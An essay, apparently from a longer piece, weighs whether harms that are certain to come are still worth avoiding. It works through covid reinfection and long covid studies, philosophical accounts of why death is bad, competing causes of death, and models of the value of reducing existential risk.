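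How people lived seems to have affected whether they caught covid-19. By the end of 2022, 87.1% of teenagers and young adults had caught the virus, compared with 56.5% of people aged 65 and over, according to Kekatos. The CDC attributed the lower rate among older people to efforts to prevent infection. Retired people also meet fewer others at work and school, so deliberate caution probably explains only part of the gap. Even so, the gap supports Grace's view more than the view that behaviour hardly mattered.

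Some people in January 2022 thought everybody would catch omicron in that winter's surge. Ashish Jha disagreed, calling this "a little bit of fatalism" in an interview broadcast by WMUK, and English data suggest he was right. *The cumulative incidence and infection hospitalisation risk of SARS-CoV-2 by variant* estimates that 35% of people in England caught the virus in the ten weeks when BA.1, the first form of omicron, was dominant. It estimates 46% for the next form, BA.2, 50% for BA.4 and BA.5 together, and 30% for the period from November 2022 to March 2023. These add up to about 1.6 infections per person in fifteen months, so covid had become a repeatable harm, as Grace expected.

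Reinfection has been closer to inevitable than first infection was. Kartal, Hoeggerl and colleagues (2026), in *Reinfection-Driven Accumulation of SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies*, followed 204 Austrian blood donors for three years after tests showed that they had caught covid. Rises in their antibodies suggest that 97% caught it again at least once and 50% at least twice. Many didn't notice a reinfection, since 18% reported none but only 3% had no sign of one in their blood.

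The 97% may be somewhat too high. The Austrian researchers counted any antibody rise above 30% as a reinfection. *Detection of SARS-CoV-2 Reinfections Using Nucleocapsid Antibody Boosting*, which describes a similar method developed by American researchers, reports that a 43% rise worked best, and even that threshold wrongly flagged about 4% of people who hadn't been reinfected. Such errors add up when each person gives several blood samples, though the two groups may have used different tests. The Austrian study also began with people who had already caught covid once, and only about half of those who joined completed it.

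### Whether waiting made the infection less dangerous

The best-known evidence on how the risk of long covid changed is Xie, Choi and Al-Aly's *Postacute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection in the Pre-Delta, Delta, and Omicron Eras* (2024). They compared the medical records of 441,583 American veterans who caught covid between March 2020 and January 2022 with those of 4.7 million who didn't. The table gives the number of long covid cases within a year per 100 infections, from the summary in I.M. Matters' *Latest COVID-19 research focuses on PASC, prophylaxis, pregnancy* (2024).

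| Period | Unvaccinated | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Before delta | 10.4 | No vaccine for most of the period |
| Delta | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| Omicron | 7.8 | 3.5 |

Someone who avoided covid in 2020 and caught it after vaccination in January 2022 had about a third of the earlier risk of long covid, so postponing infection was very valuable to them. Xie and colleagues attributed about 72% of the fall in risk to vaccines and the rest to other changes over time. *Risk of long COVID declined over course of pandemic* (Sauerwein, 2024) lists changes in the virus and better care among these. The fall supports Grace's claim that later was better. It also supports Mowshowitz's claim that much of the improvement had already happened, since vaccines accounted for most of it and Grace's friends had probably had theirs.

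Veterans are mostly older men, and the study counted a wide range of new illnesses, so 3.5% doesn't measure Mowshowitz's "serious" long covid. But his reductions for vaccination, symptomless infection and omicron bring the chance of any lasting problem to about 2%, not far below what Xie and colleagues found. Applying his last three reductions to 3.5% instead gives a serious risk of about 0.5%. That is higher than his estimate, but a healthy 35-year-old is probably at lower risk than the average veteran.

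The risk seems to have fallen again soon after Grace wrote. *Long-term outcomes of SARS-CoV-2 variants and other respiratory infections* followed people in England and estimated their chance of new long-term symptoms after an infection, adjusting for health and vaccination. The chance was 27% to 34% in each period up to and including BA.1, and 11% to 14% in every later period. Someone who avoided covid in January 2022 and caught it that summer may therefore have halved their risk, which strongly supports Grace.

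These percentages include many mild symptoms, and covid didn't cause all of them. In the BA.2 and BA.5 periods, 8–9% of people with other respiratory infections also developed long-term symptoms. By then covid was only slightly worse than other infections on this measure, which fits Mowshowitz's view that long covid isn't fundamentally different from the lasting effects of other diseases. More of the later patients had had covid before, which could explain part of the fall.

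The number of people living with long covid gives a rough check on Bell's 2.8%. On 2 January 2022, about 2.1% of people in Britain said they had long covid, according to the official survey that Mowshowitz cites. A year later, according to Bosworth, Shenhuy and colleagues' *Risk of New-Onset Long COVID Following Reinfection*, the figure was 3.1%, or 2 million people, of whom 1.5 million said it limited their daily activities. In England, the BA.1, BA.2 and BA.4/5 periods brought about 1.3 infections per person. If 2.8% of those infections had caused lifelong illness, about 3.7% of people would have had long covid from those infections alone. Bell's figure was for a woman of 35, whose risk was above average, so it may have been right for her, but it was too high for the population as a whole. Mowshowitz seems to have been closer on the scale of lasting harm.

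### What another infection adds

Grace's first reason and Mowshowitz's reply about the offset both depend on how dangerous a second infection is compared with a first. Bosworth and colleagues studied this in a random sample of the British population. Researchers tested the participants regularly, so they also found infections without symptoms. Among people aged 16 and over, 4.0% reported long covid three to five months after a first infection and 2.4% after a second. The figures for long covid that limited daily activities were 2.8% and 1.6%.

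These results allow an estimate of the offset for someone who is certain to catch covid later. If they avoid it now, the later infection is their first and carries a 4.0% risk. If they catch it now as well, their total risk is 4.0% plus 2.4% of the 96% who escape the first time, or 6.3%. Avoiding the present infection therefore lowers their risk by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 4 points if no later infection were coming. The certainty of a later infection removes about 42% of the value of avoiding this one.

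People with second infections were younger on average (47, compared with 54) and had caught covid later. After Bosworth and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the odds of long covid were 28% lower after a second infection than after a first. On that basis, a later infection removes only about 30% of the value of avoiding one now. The study excluded anyone who already had long covid before their second infection, so some of the difference probably comes from excluding vulnerable people and not from immunity. Symptoms were also self-reported, and there was no uninfected group for comparison.

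A survey of health workers in Quebec supports Mowshowitz's position more strongly. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that 14.8% had long covid after a first infection, 5.8% after a second and 5.3% after a third. The same calculation gives an offset of about two-thirds. But many of the first infections came from the original strain, which carried the highest risk, so part of the drop reflects the change in strains over time.

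The Quebec survey also found that, among people who answered online, 13.7% of those with one infection had experienced long covid, compared with 37.0% of those with three. But the per-infection risks of 14.8%, 5.8% and 5.3% compound to only 24%. The rest of the gap may arise because people who catch covid three times, or who remember and report three infections, are more exposed or in worse health. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to what two more infections would do to someone who has had one.

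For someone who has already had covid, the relevant comparison is between catching it again and not catching it again. CIDRAP's *COVID reinfection may raise risk of persistent symptoms by 35%* summarises an American study, posted in 2025, that matched people who caught omicron as a reinfection with similar people who had no recorded reinfection, 424,616 people in all. Over the next year, 11.1% of the reinfected group developed long covid, compared with 8.2% of the others, so reinfection added about 3 percentage points. It added 1.1 points for people aged 18 to 25 and about 3.5 for those over 35. Grace's guess that later infections were "far from free" looks right.

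One weakness of this study could make its estimate too high. It relied on hospital records, and according to its abstract, *Incidence of Long COVID Following Reinfection with COVID-19*, a machine-learning program identified long covid from them. People with a recorded reinfection had recently had contact with the health system, which gives doctors more chances to note other problems. Missed reinfections in the comparison group would lower the estimate. The 8.2% in that group could include missed reinfections, slow effects of the first infection and illnesses unrelated to covid.

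The evidence is mixed on whether reinfection raises children's risk of long covid. Northwestern University's *Reinfection Raises Long COVID Risk in Children and Adolescents* describes a study of 40 American hospitals and health systems in which doctors diagnosed long covid more than twice as often after a second infection as after a first in the same period. Bosworth and colleagues found no clear difference among British children, with rates of 1.0% after a first infection and 0.6% after a second. *SARS-CoV-2 reinfection* (2026) reports nearly ten times the odds of long covid in reinfected children aged eight or over, but that group had only seven confirmed reinfections, and the plausible range runs from 1.6 to 58 times.

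It is still uncertain whether the same people are vulnerable each time. Hadley, Yoo and colleagues, in *Insights from an N3C RECOVER EHR-based cohort study characterizing SARS-CoV-2 reinfections*, found that people with a severe first infection tended to have a severe second one. This suggests that the outcomes of successive infections aren't entirely independent, and that people who came through one infection easily can expect a lower risk from the next. Some risk remains, since about one in 40 of the adults in the British study who had escaped long covid the first time reported it after their second infection.

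A second covid infection is typically milder than the first. In *Epidemiological Trends of COVID‐19 Infection and Symptom Incidence in China*, a study of people who caught covid twice, 90% had symptoms the first time and 52% the second. Fever fell from 74% to 22%, but about a quarter lost some of their sense of smell or taste both times. A milder typical case therefore doesn't mean that every kind of harm has shrunk equally.

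Ziyad Al-Aly, who co-wrote the study of veterans, compared reinfection to Russian roulette in an interview published by Michigan Public (2023). He said the odds of long covid were lower after a second infection than after a first, but people kept taking the risk. He hoped that reinfection would eventually add only a trivial risk, but acknowledged that there were no data on third or fourth infections. Better data may be hard to get because so few uninfected people remain for comparison. *Long COVID in children and young people* notes that over 99% of English adolescents had antibodies to the virus by 2022, which left its researchers without an uninfected group.

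### What avoiding covid in January 2022 was worth

These findings can replace some of the guesses in the formula. The English data suggest that a later covid infection would be half as dangerous as one in January 2022. If someone was certain to catch covid later, and infection in January would cancel between 30% and 67% of the later harm, the offset is between 15% and 33% of the harm from the January infection. Avoiding that infection therefore kept at least two-thirds of its value, so inevitability was a poor reason for giving up. This estimate may slightly overstate the value of avoidance, because part of the fall in danger could have come from earlier infections.

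Preventing two-thirds of a small harm may still not be worth much trouble. Suppose strong precautions prevented an infection half the time, as in Mowshowitz's example, and avoidance kept three-quarters of its value. With his 0.2% risk and an illness lasting ten years, being careful through the winter wave saved about three days of health on average. With Bell's 90 days per infection, it saved about five weeks. If precautions made each day 10% worse, the loss over ten weeks would equal seven days, which is more than the first estimate of the benefit but less than the second. The right choice depended mostly on how long severe long covid lasts.

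Grace and Mowshowitz recommended much the same thing for that winter, since he thought omicron was worth avoiding during the few weeks of its peak. He objected to continuing the precautions indefinitely, and the numbers support that objection. The Austrian donors caught covid again about once every two years. Halving that rate for five years would prevent little more than one infection, which at a 0.2% risk would save about 48 days even if every severe case lasted 50 years. Five years of the same precautions would take up the equivalent of 180 days. Less burdensome measures can still be worthwhile when strict ones are not, and Mowshowitz continued to support vaccination and air filters.

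## Death: a harm nobody escapes

Unlike covid, death happens to everyone, and only once, so in the earlier formula for avoiding one exposure, the chance of the later harm and the share of it that an early harm would cancel are both exactly 1. If inevitability alone could make avoiding a harm worthless, it would make saving a life worthless. But hardly anyone thinks it is pointless to save a child from drowning because the child will die some day anyway.

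The usual explanation is the deprivation account, which says that death is bad for people because of the life it takes from them. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) argued that nothing about being dead could explain why death is bad. If being dead were itself bad, it would get worse the longer it lasted, and Shakespeare would by now have suffered more of it than Proust. Nagel also thought that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and spending twenty years in a coma before dying without waking. Those twenty years are worth nothing without the experiences and activities that make life good.

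The Jewish Chronicle's *Is death bad?* retells a story in which the philosopher Shelly Kagan compares two ways of losing a friend. In the first, your friend leaves on a space voyage so long that you will be dead before it ends. In the second, the spaceship explodes on take-off and kills your friend. The second seems worse, and the obvious reason is what your friend loses.

On the deprivation account, it matters a great deal when a person dies. Someone who dies at 30 and would otherwise have died at 80 loses fifty years. This figure already accounts for the later death, without which the loss would be larger. Death is therefore like the incurable condition in the earlier example, where a later start spared the person years of illness, and unlike the ten days of pain, which lasted just as long whenever they came.

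The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus objected that death can't be bad for the person who dies, because by then that person no longer exists. In *Death and the Value of Life*, McMahan (1988) thinks that a person must exist at the time to suffer other misfortunes, but that this condition doesn't apply to death. He also shows that even if Epicurus were right, a death could still be worth avoiding, because living on can be good for the person, who would exist to enjoy it.

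### Whether a limit that everyone shares is a loss

Nagel thought that inevitability raised the most serious difficulty for the view that death is always bad. People regard the death of Keats at 25 as tragic, but not the death of Tolstoy at 82. Blindness isn't a misfortune for a mole, and it wouldn't be one for people if it were their natural condition. Perhaps dying at the end of a normal lifespan isn't a misfortune either.

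Nagel gave two reasons to doubt this. People know what death takes from them, whereas a mole has never known sight. And although an observer can see that human lives end within about a century, a person's own experience contains no such limit, so the future looks open to them and death cuts it off. Nagel wrote that if people normally lived for a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy, and that as things are, it may just be "a more widespread tragedy".

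He also asked readers to suppose that everyone was bound to die after six months of physical agony. Knowing that nobody could escape it wouldn't make the agony any less unpleasant, and he saw no reason why a deprivation should be different.

A possible reason, though, is that agony hurts whatever the alternative was, while a deprivation is bad only by comparison with something the person could have had. In the Jewish Chronicle article's example, people who don't win the lottery miss out on millions of pounds, but it makes little sense for them to regret it. Draper (1999), in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*, accepts that death deprives people of life's benefits and that a typical premature death is a terrible misfortune, but finds little reason for distress at the prospect of dying at an advanced age.

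McMahan objects to comparing death with every imaginable future. Some are wonderful and others are dreadful, so the comparison could make any death look bad or good. And if every death takes away an unlimited amount of possible life, it is hard to explain why dying at 30 is worse than dying at 80. He would compare a death with what would have happened without it, which is usually some more years of life and then a death from another cause.

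The dispute over how sad it is that human lives are limited hardly affects whether a particular death is worth preventing. Nagel considers the view that people object only to evils added to the inevitable ones. Even on that view, Keats's death counts as a loss, because other people of his time lived decades longer.

Inevitability might still change how people should feel about death. Kagan gives the case on each side in *Death* (2012), based on his Yale lectures. One side comes from Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677), which maintains that grief over losing something good eases once people see that nothing could have saved it. Spinoza points out that nobody pities babies for being unable to walk or talk, but everyone would if most people were born as adults and only a few as babies. Disappointment seems to presuppose that things could have gone better, which would explain why nobody is upset that two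 and two make four. Where things couldn't have gone better, disappointment may be a kind of mistake.

Kagan illustrates the opposite view with Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, whose narrator resents even the fact that two and two make four. He can't do anything about it, and for him that makes it worse. Someone could feel the same way about death and regard their helplessness as a second misfortune.

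It is hard to say which of these reactions is right, and perhaps neither is required. But Spinoza's consolation applies only when nothing could have prevented the loss. It therefore applies to dying at some time or other, but not to dying this week from an infection that antibiotics would cure. A person can calmly accept that they will die someday and still take the antibiotics.

Changing one's attitudes might reduce the harm of death as well as the distress it causes, since a person who wants less from the future has less to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this possibility but warns that such efforts may backfire if people take them to extremes. Someone who gave up every attachment to avoid losing anything by dying would also give up most of their reasons for living.

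McMahan describes a case where death is inevitable in an unusually strict sense. A young woman, Genette, dies of a genetic condition that nobody could possibly cure, and anyone born without it would have been a different person. One response is that her death is no misfortune, because she had the longest life she could have had. Another is to compare her with a very similar woman who lacks the defect. A third is to ask how she would have fared if something had suppressed the effects of her condition, even though the laws of nature rule that out. McMahan doesn't choose between them. Whichever is right, trying to prevent Genette's death was pointless because nothing would have worked, which is true of very few deaths.

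### When a second death is close behind the first

In another of McMahan's cases, a bus kills two men, Joe, who is 29 and a half, and Schmoe, who has just turned 30. Schmoe was in excellent health, but an autopsy shows that Joe had a disease without symptoms that would have killed him within two months. The bus therefore took decades of life from Schmoe and at most two months from Joe. If a bystander who knew all this could have pulled only one of them out of the way, it seems they should have saved Schmoe.

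Joe's mother is unlikely to find this comforting. She could say that everyone would have called it a tragedy for so young a man if the disease had killed him two months later, so his dying even sooner can't be less bad. Joe lost about fifty years of life, yet the bus took only two months of them, and the disease took none because he didn't live long enough to die of it.

The same problem arises for a young cavalry officer in the Charge of the Light Brigade, a disastrous British attack in the Crimean War. A soldier named Ivan shoots him dead. If Ivan had missed, another soldier, Boris, would have killed him a few seconds later. By the reasoning about Joe, Ivan's bullet deprived the officer of only those few seconds, as in the earlier case of Batman and the cannonball. McMahan cannot accept this conclusion.

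His solution is to imagine away the whole chain of causes that led to a death, not just the last one, when asking what would have happened if the person hadn't died. The chain that led to Ivan's shot includes the battle and the war. Without the war, Boris would not have been there either, so the officer would probably have had a long life. Joe's disease isn't part of the chain that led to the bus accident, so without that chain he would have lived only two more months.

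McMahan's proposal gives sensible answers in these cases, but it works only if we can tell where one chain ends and another begins. Suppose Boris had been a jealous rival who would have shot the officer that day wherever he was. Removing the war would then leave Boris in place, and the loss from Ivan's bullet would shrink to almost nothing, even though the officer's last moments and prospects would be the same. McMahan calls his proposal a tentative sketch, and he does not provide the analysis it needs of the difference between a cause and a mere background condition.

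His answer to Joe's mother is more convincing. She is right that Joe suffered a terrible misfortune, but that misfortune was the loss of his future, not the bus accident by itself. The accident and the disease together caused that loss, so nobody has to divide the fifty years between them.

This seems to imply that very old people are just as unfortunate. Suppose Gerry, who has reached the biological limit of human life, dies of a heart attack. He had no future to look forward to either, because something else would soon have killed him. McMahan accepts that Gerry suffers a misfortune, as everyone does, because of ageing, disease and injury. But Joe deserves more pity, because he has had much less life than he could have expected, while Gerry has had a full life by any reasonable expectation.

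McMahan also distinguishes how much a person loses in an event from how well their life went as a whole. Faust and Fred are old men whose lives have been equally long and good. Faust drinks an elixir that gives him the body of an eighteen-year-old, and immediately afterward a bus hits and kills both men. Faust loses a second youth and Fred loses very little, but their lives as a whole were equally good.

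People deciding whether to prevent a death need to know what good preventing it would do. McMahan illustrates this with Mort, a 30-year-old cancer patient who dies of a haemorrhage. It makes sense to pity Mort for losing the life he would have had without cancer. But doctors deciding beforehand whether to prevent the haemorrhage should consider the life he would still have with cancer. If he would live only a few more days, in agony, preventing the haemorrhage may do him no good.

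The same test gives clear answers about Joe. Suppose he would live another fifty years without either danger. Saving him from the bus alone gains him two months. Curing the disease alone gains him nothing, because the bus still kills him today. Doing both gains him fifty years. The value of each rescue depends on whether the other happens, so a bystander who assumes that Joe is doomed may badly underestimate the value of saving him. With even a 1% chance that doctors will find and cure the disease in time, saving him from the bus gains him about eight months on average instead of two.

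McMahan's last puzzle shows that the badness of a death can be a poor guide to whether to avoid it. A newborn baby has a condition that will kill it at one month. Treatment would cure the condition but make death at 35 inevitable. McMahan thinks the death at 35 is worse, because an adult has plans and attachments and a much closer psychological connection to the future they lose. Someone who wanted the baby to have the least bad death would therefore refuse the treatment. Most people would give it, since it adds almost 35 years of life. McMahan concludes that it can be better to suffer a worse death.

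### Competing causes of death

Few people are in Joe's position, with one fatal danger hours away and another certain to follow. Most face many dangers at once, none of which is certain to be the one that kills them. Demographers call these competing risks.

Suppose that someone faces two independent dangers with constant hazard rates *a* and *b*. If the rates are low, the total hazard is close to *a* + *b*, so by the earlier formula for waiting times, life expectancy is 1/(*a* + *b*). Removing the first danger raises it to 1/*b*. The gain is

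1/*b* − 1/(*a* + *b*) = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] × (1/*b*).

The first factor in the product is the chance that the danger would have killed the person. The second is how long they can expect to live after escaping it.

| Hazard removed | Hazard remaining | Life expectancy before | Life expectancy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1% a year | 50 years | 100 years | 50 years |
| 1% a year | 9% a year | 10 years | 11.1 years | 1.1 years |
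| 9% a year | 1% a year | 10 years | 100 years | 90 years |

Removing the same 1% hazard is worth about 45 times as much in the first row as in the second. A large second danger reduces the gain because it makes the first danger less likely to be the cause of death and shortens the extra life of anyone who escapes the first. Both people in these rows are certain to die of the remaining danger eventually, so the difference in value comes from how soon that is likely to happen.

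The risk of dying rises with age, so eliminating one disease adds less to life expectancy than many people expect. Cancer causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States, but demographers have generally estimated that eliminating it would add only about three years to life expectancy. If the risk of dying were the same at every age, removing a fifth of it would raise a life expectancy of 80 years to 100.

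The difference arises because an adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. If cancer made up a fifth of the risk at every age, eliminating it would give each person the risk of someone about 2.6 years younger (8 × log₂(1/0.8)), so people would live about 2.6 years longer on average. Cancer actually makes up a larger share of deaths in late middle age, when people have more years left to lose, which helps explain why the estimates are a little higher.

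People would also share the benefit unevenly. About four in five would gain nothing, because they would have died of something else first. For the average gain to be three years, the remaining fifth must gain about fifteen years each. A cancer patient who says "if this doesn't kill me, something else will" is right, but that other death would come about fifteen years later on average.

Such estimates usually assume that people who die of cancer would otherwise have been as healthy as others their age. Many of them smoked, and smoking also damages the heart and lungs, so they might have gained less than fifteen years by avoiding cancer.

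### How protection against one danger affects the others

Joe's two rescues were worth far more together than separately, and the same is true of competing hazards. Suppose someone faces two diseases, each with a hazard of 10% a year, and a background hazard of 1%. Their life expectancy is about 4.8 years. Curing either disease raises it to 9.1 years, a gain of 4.3. Curing the other one as well raises it to 100 years, a gain of 91. The diseases are equally dangerous, but whichever cure comes second does about twenty times as much good. (Avoiding parties had the same pattern, with each party missed making the next one more worth missing.)

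People may notice this and act on it. *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997) argues that because nobody can die twice, people won't waste effort on dangers that are not the most immediate. This is rational fatalism across several diseases instead of within one. It weakens when a public health programme removes one danger, because people then have more reason to protect themselves against the rest. The published version, *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999), concludes that judging a programme only by its effect on the disease it targets may significantly underestimate its benefits.

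Dow and colleagues' evidence comes from vaccinating pregnant women against tetanus, which protects newborns from the disease but has no direct effect on their birth weight. *The Production of Child Health in Kenya* (Mwabu 2008) reports that they found a strong positive effect of vaccination during pregnancy on birth weight in surveys from Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Their explanation is that mothers whose babies were safer from tetanus had more reason to invest in other care during pregnancy, and that this care made the babies heavier.

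Mwabu found a similar association in a 1994 Kenyan survey, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation. His data couldn't show whether vaccination led mothers to seek more care, and only 54% of the children had a recorded birth weight, mostly those born in clinics.

At least part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. A woman who goes to a clinic for a vaccination may receive other care there, and women who go may already be healthier or more cautious. Dow and colleagues observed the same mothers repeatedly, which helps to rule out lasting differences between mothers as the cause, but helps less with changes in a mother's circumstances from one pregnancy to the next.

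A referee of Mwabu's paper thought the whole approach inconsistent, since it finds that vaccination affects birth weight while assuming that vaccination has no direct effect on it. Mwabu replied that the estimate reflects the additional care that vaccination leads to, and would fall to zero if the data included all of that care. This removes the inconsistency, but care that a nurse provides during the same visit would produce the same result, even if no mother had thought about her baby's chances of survival.

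The small size of the incentive is another reason for doubt. Suppose that good care in pregnancy saves 10 babies in 100 from dangers other than tetanus, and that tetanus kills 6% of newborns whose mothers are unvaccinated. Without the vaccine, about 9.4 of those 10 babies also survive tetanus. With it, all 10 do, so vaccination makes the care only about 6% more valuable. If tetanus killed half of all newborns, vaccination would double the value of the care. At more realistic death rates, mothers would have to respond a great deal to a small improvement, or believe that tetanus was much more common than it was, to produce a strong effect on birth weight.

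But the arithmetic holds even if no mother changes what she does, because vaccination means that more of the babies saved by good care go on to live.

Inevitability can count against avoiding a harm when another cause will soon bring about the same harm. Suppose a slow-growing tumour would kill a patient in five years, but heart failure is certain to kill them within one. Removing the tumour would not extend their life, and they would spend part of their last year recovering from the operation. For a healthy person of 50 with the same tumour, the operation might add thirty years. Both patients will die of something else after the operation, but only the first will die too soon to benefit from it.

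## Human extinction if it is certain in the end

Humanity may be like a patient with several fatal diseases. If the risk of extinction stays at any fixed level above zero, extinction is certain in the long run. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries. At 0.1% a century, that chance is 99%, but the chance of surviving ten thousand centuries is about 1 in 22,000.

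In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad lists several estimates near the higher figure. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects.)

If a risk this high persists, people who prevent one catastrophe can expect another to destroy humanity fairly soon. Several writers conclude that preventing any one risk is less valuable than it seems, according to Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities. This claim is weaker than the inevitability argument, and a simple model shows by how much.

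### The value of one safer century

Thorstad takes the model from Ord. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, that the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. Let *V* be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − *r*, humanity gets through the present century, which is worth *v*, and then faces the same prospects again, which are worth *V*. So *V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which gives

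*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting later risks. Humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. Getting through it is worth *v* + *V*, which equals *v*/*r*, so the reduction is worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

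Halving the risk is worth the same whatever its starting level, so cutting it from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to be what saves humanity, but the future it saves is shorter in the same proportion.

Reducing the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. A reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005*v* if the risk starts at 20%, and 0.5*v* if it starts at 0.2%. Someone who thinks humanity is in great danger should therefore value that reduction a hundredth as much as an optimist does.

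The most that anyone can gain by reducing this century's risk is *v*, the value of one century, and that would require eliminating the risk entirely. In this model, persistent risk therefore limits the value of acting now but doesn't reduce it to zero. The limit is also high. With eight billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of human life, so reducing this century's risk by one millionth of its level is worth 800,000 of those years, or ten thousand lives of eighty years each.

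Thorstad gives a much smaller example, a reduction of one trillionth in existential risk. On the same assumptions, this is worth about ten months of one person's life, and he points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. He disputes that reducing existential risk has astronomical value but accepts that it could still be quite valuable.

### Why other dangers lower the estimate

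The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that this holds only if the reduction applies to the cumulative probability of extinction over the whole billion years. Humanity would have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long only if the risk in every century stayed below about two in a million. This seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require people to make the world about 100,000 times safer than pessimists think it is, and to keep it that way.

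Thorstad's other main example concerns biological threats. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% could cost as little as 12.5 cents per year of life saved. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on for a million years. Adding a total extinction risk of 20% a century raises the cost to $50, because something else would probably kill the people the programme saves, or prevent their descendants from being born. If the programme lowers the risk in only one century, the cost rises to $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

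This is the earlier point about competing causes of death, applied to a species. If the biological risk is 0.5% a century, the programme costs $1,000 per year of life when the total risk is 20% a century, but $50 when the total risk is 1%.

Economists can treat the chance of extinction as a reason to discount the future, since people may not exist to enjoy later benefits. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds the risk of extinction to a model in which the risk of dying is enough to produce a constant discount rate. Its subtitle is "Acknowledging Extinction Risk Reduces the Incentive to Prevent It". The effect is smaller than this suggests, because a risk of 20% a century is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.22% a year, which makes an endless future worth about 450 years of life at today's level. At the 3% rate used earlier for pain and carbon dioxide, even a future with no risk of extinction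 is worth only about 33 years.

### Later centuries that are worth more

The cap of one century assumes that every century has the same value. If future centuries hold more people or better lives, surviving this one is worth more. Thorstad considers several ways value could grow. With linear growth, for example, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth *fv*/*r*. If value grows with the square of time, the reduction is worth *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*². The table gives the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth.

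| Growth in value | 20% risk | 2% risk | 0.2% risk | 0.02% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Square of time | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cube of time | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

Extinction is certain in every cell of this table, yet the values differ by a factor of nearly a trillion. Thorstad emphasises the difference between columns, which shows that with any growth at all, a pessimist about risk should value the reduction much less than an optimist does. But the first column also shows how much growth matters to a pessimist. Growth could follow the cube of time if humanity settled space in every direction at once. Thorstad doubts this will happen, partly because demographers expect the human population to shrink.

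The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that very advanced technology might make it possible to create an enormous amount of welfare in a short time, so humanity could achieve immense value even if it were doomed in the long run. Suppose that every century after this one would be worth 1,000*v*, and that the risk stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 80*v* instead of 0.1*v*. Nobody knows how likely such a jump in value is, but the example shows that a doomed humanity could still have much to lose.

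Protection that lasts beyond this century also raises the value. Removing all risk for ten centuries is worth 10*v* if value is constant. If people reduce the risk in every future century by a fraction *f*, the gain is

(*v*/*r*) × *f*/(1 − *f*).

At a 20% risk, a permanent cut of 10% is worth only five-ninths of a century. A permanent cut of 90% is worth 45 centuries, because it lowers the risk from 20% to 2%. The gain grows without limit as the cut approaches 100%, though Thorstad knows of no proposal that would remove all risk forever.

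### The time of perils

Many people who think the risk is high now also expect it to fall. The time of perils hypothesis is that the risk will become very low if humanity survives the present dangerous period. Suppose that this period lasts *N* centuries, including this one, with a risk of *r* in each. Afterwards the risk falls permanently to a much lower level, and the future from then on is worth *V*ₛ. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

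*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)*ᴺ*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)*ᴺ*⁻¹*V*ₛ.

The first part is what humanity gains during the dangerous period, which is always less than *v*. The second part is usually the one that matters. The effort adds *fr* to the chance of surviving this century, humanity must then survive the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries, and only after that does it reach the safe future. With a 20% risk during the dangerous period, a reduction of a tenth this century is worth:

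| Later risk per century | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

Reducing risk now is extremely valuable if a short dangerous period will be followed by a very safe one. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the later safety hardly matters, because humanity is so unlikely to reach it. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of dying over a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and should put a lot of effort into it. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do about today's risk, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

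Muñoz Morán works in years instead of centuries and allows a precaution to last for any length of time. In one of his examples, the annual risk is about 0.22% for a hundred years and 0.01% after that. Halving the risk for the next five years is then worth 28.6 years of a world like the present one. If the risk stayed at 0.22% forever, the same precaution would still be worth about 2.5 years, half the time it lasts. Most of its value in this example therefore comes from the later fall in risk.

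### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall fast enough. Pessimists mostly think it is high because new technology has made people more able to destroy themselves. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Pessimists who expect it to fall need a reason to think that people will soon learn to manage these dangers.

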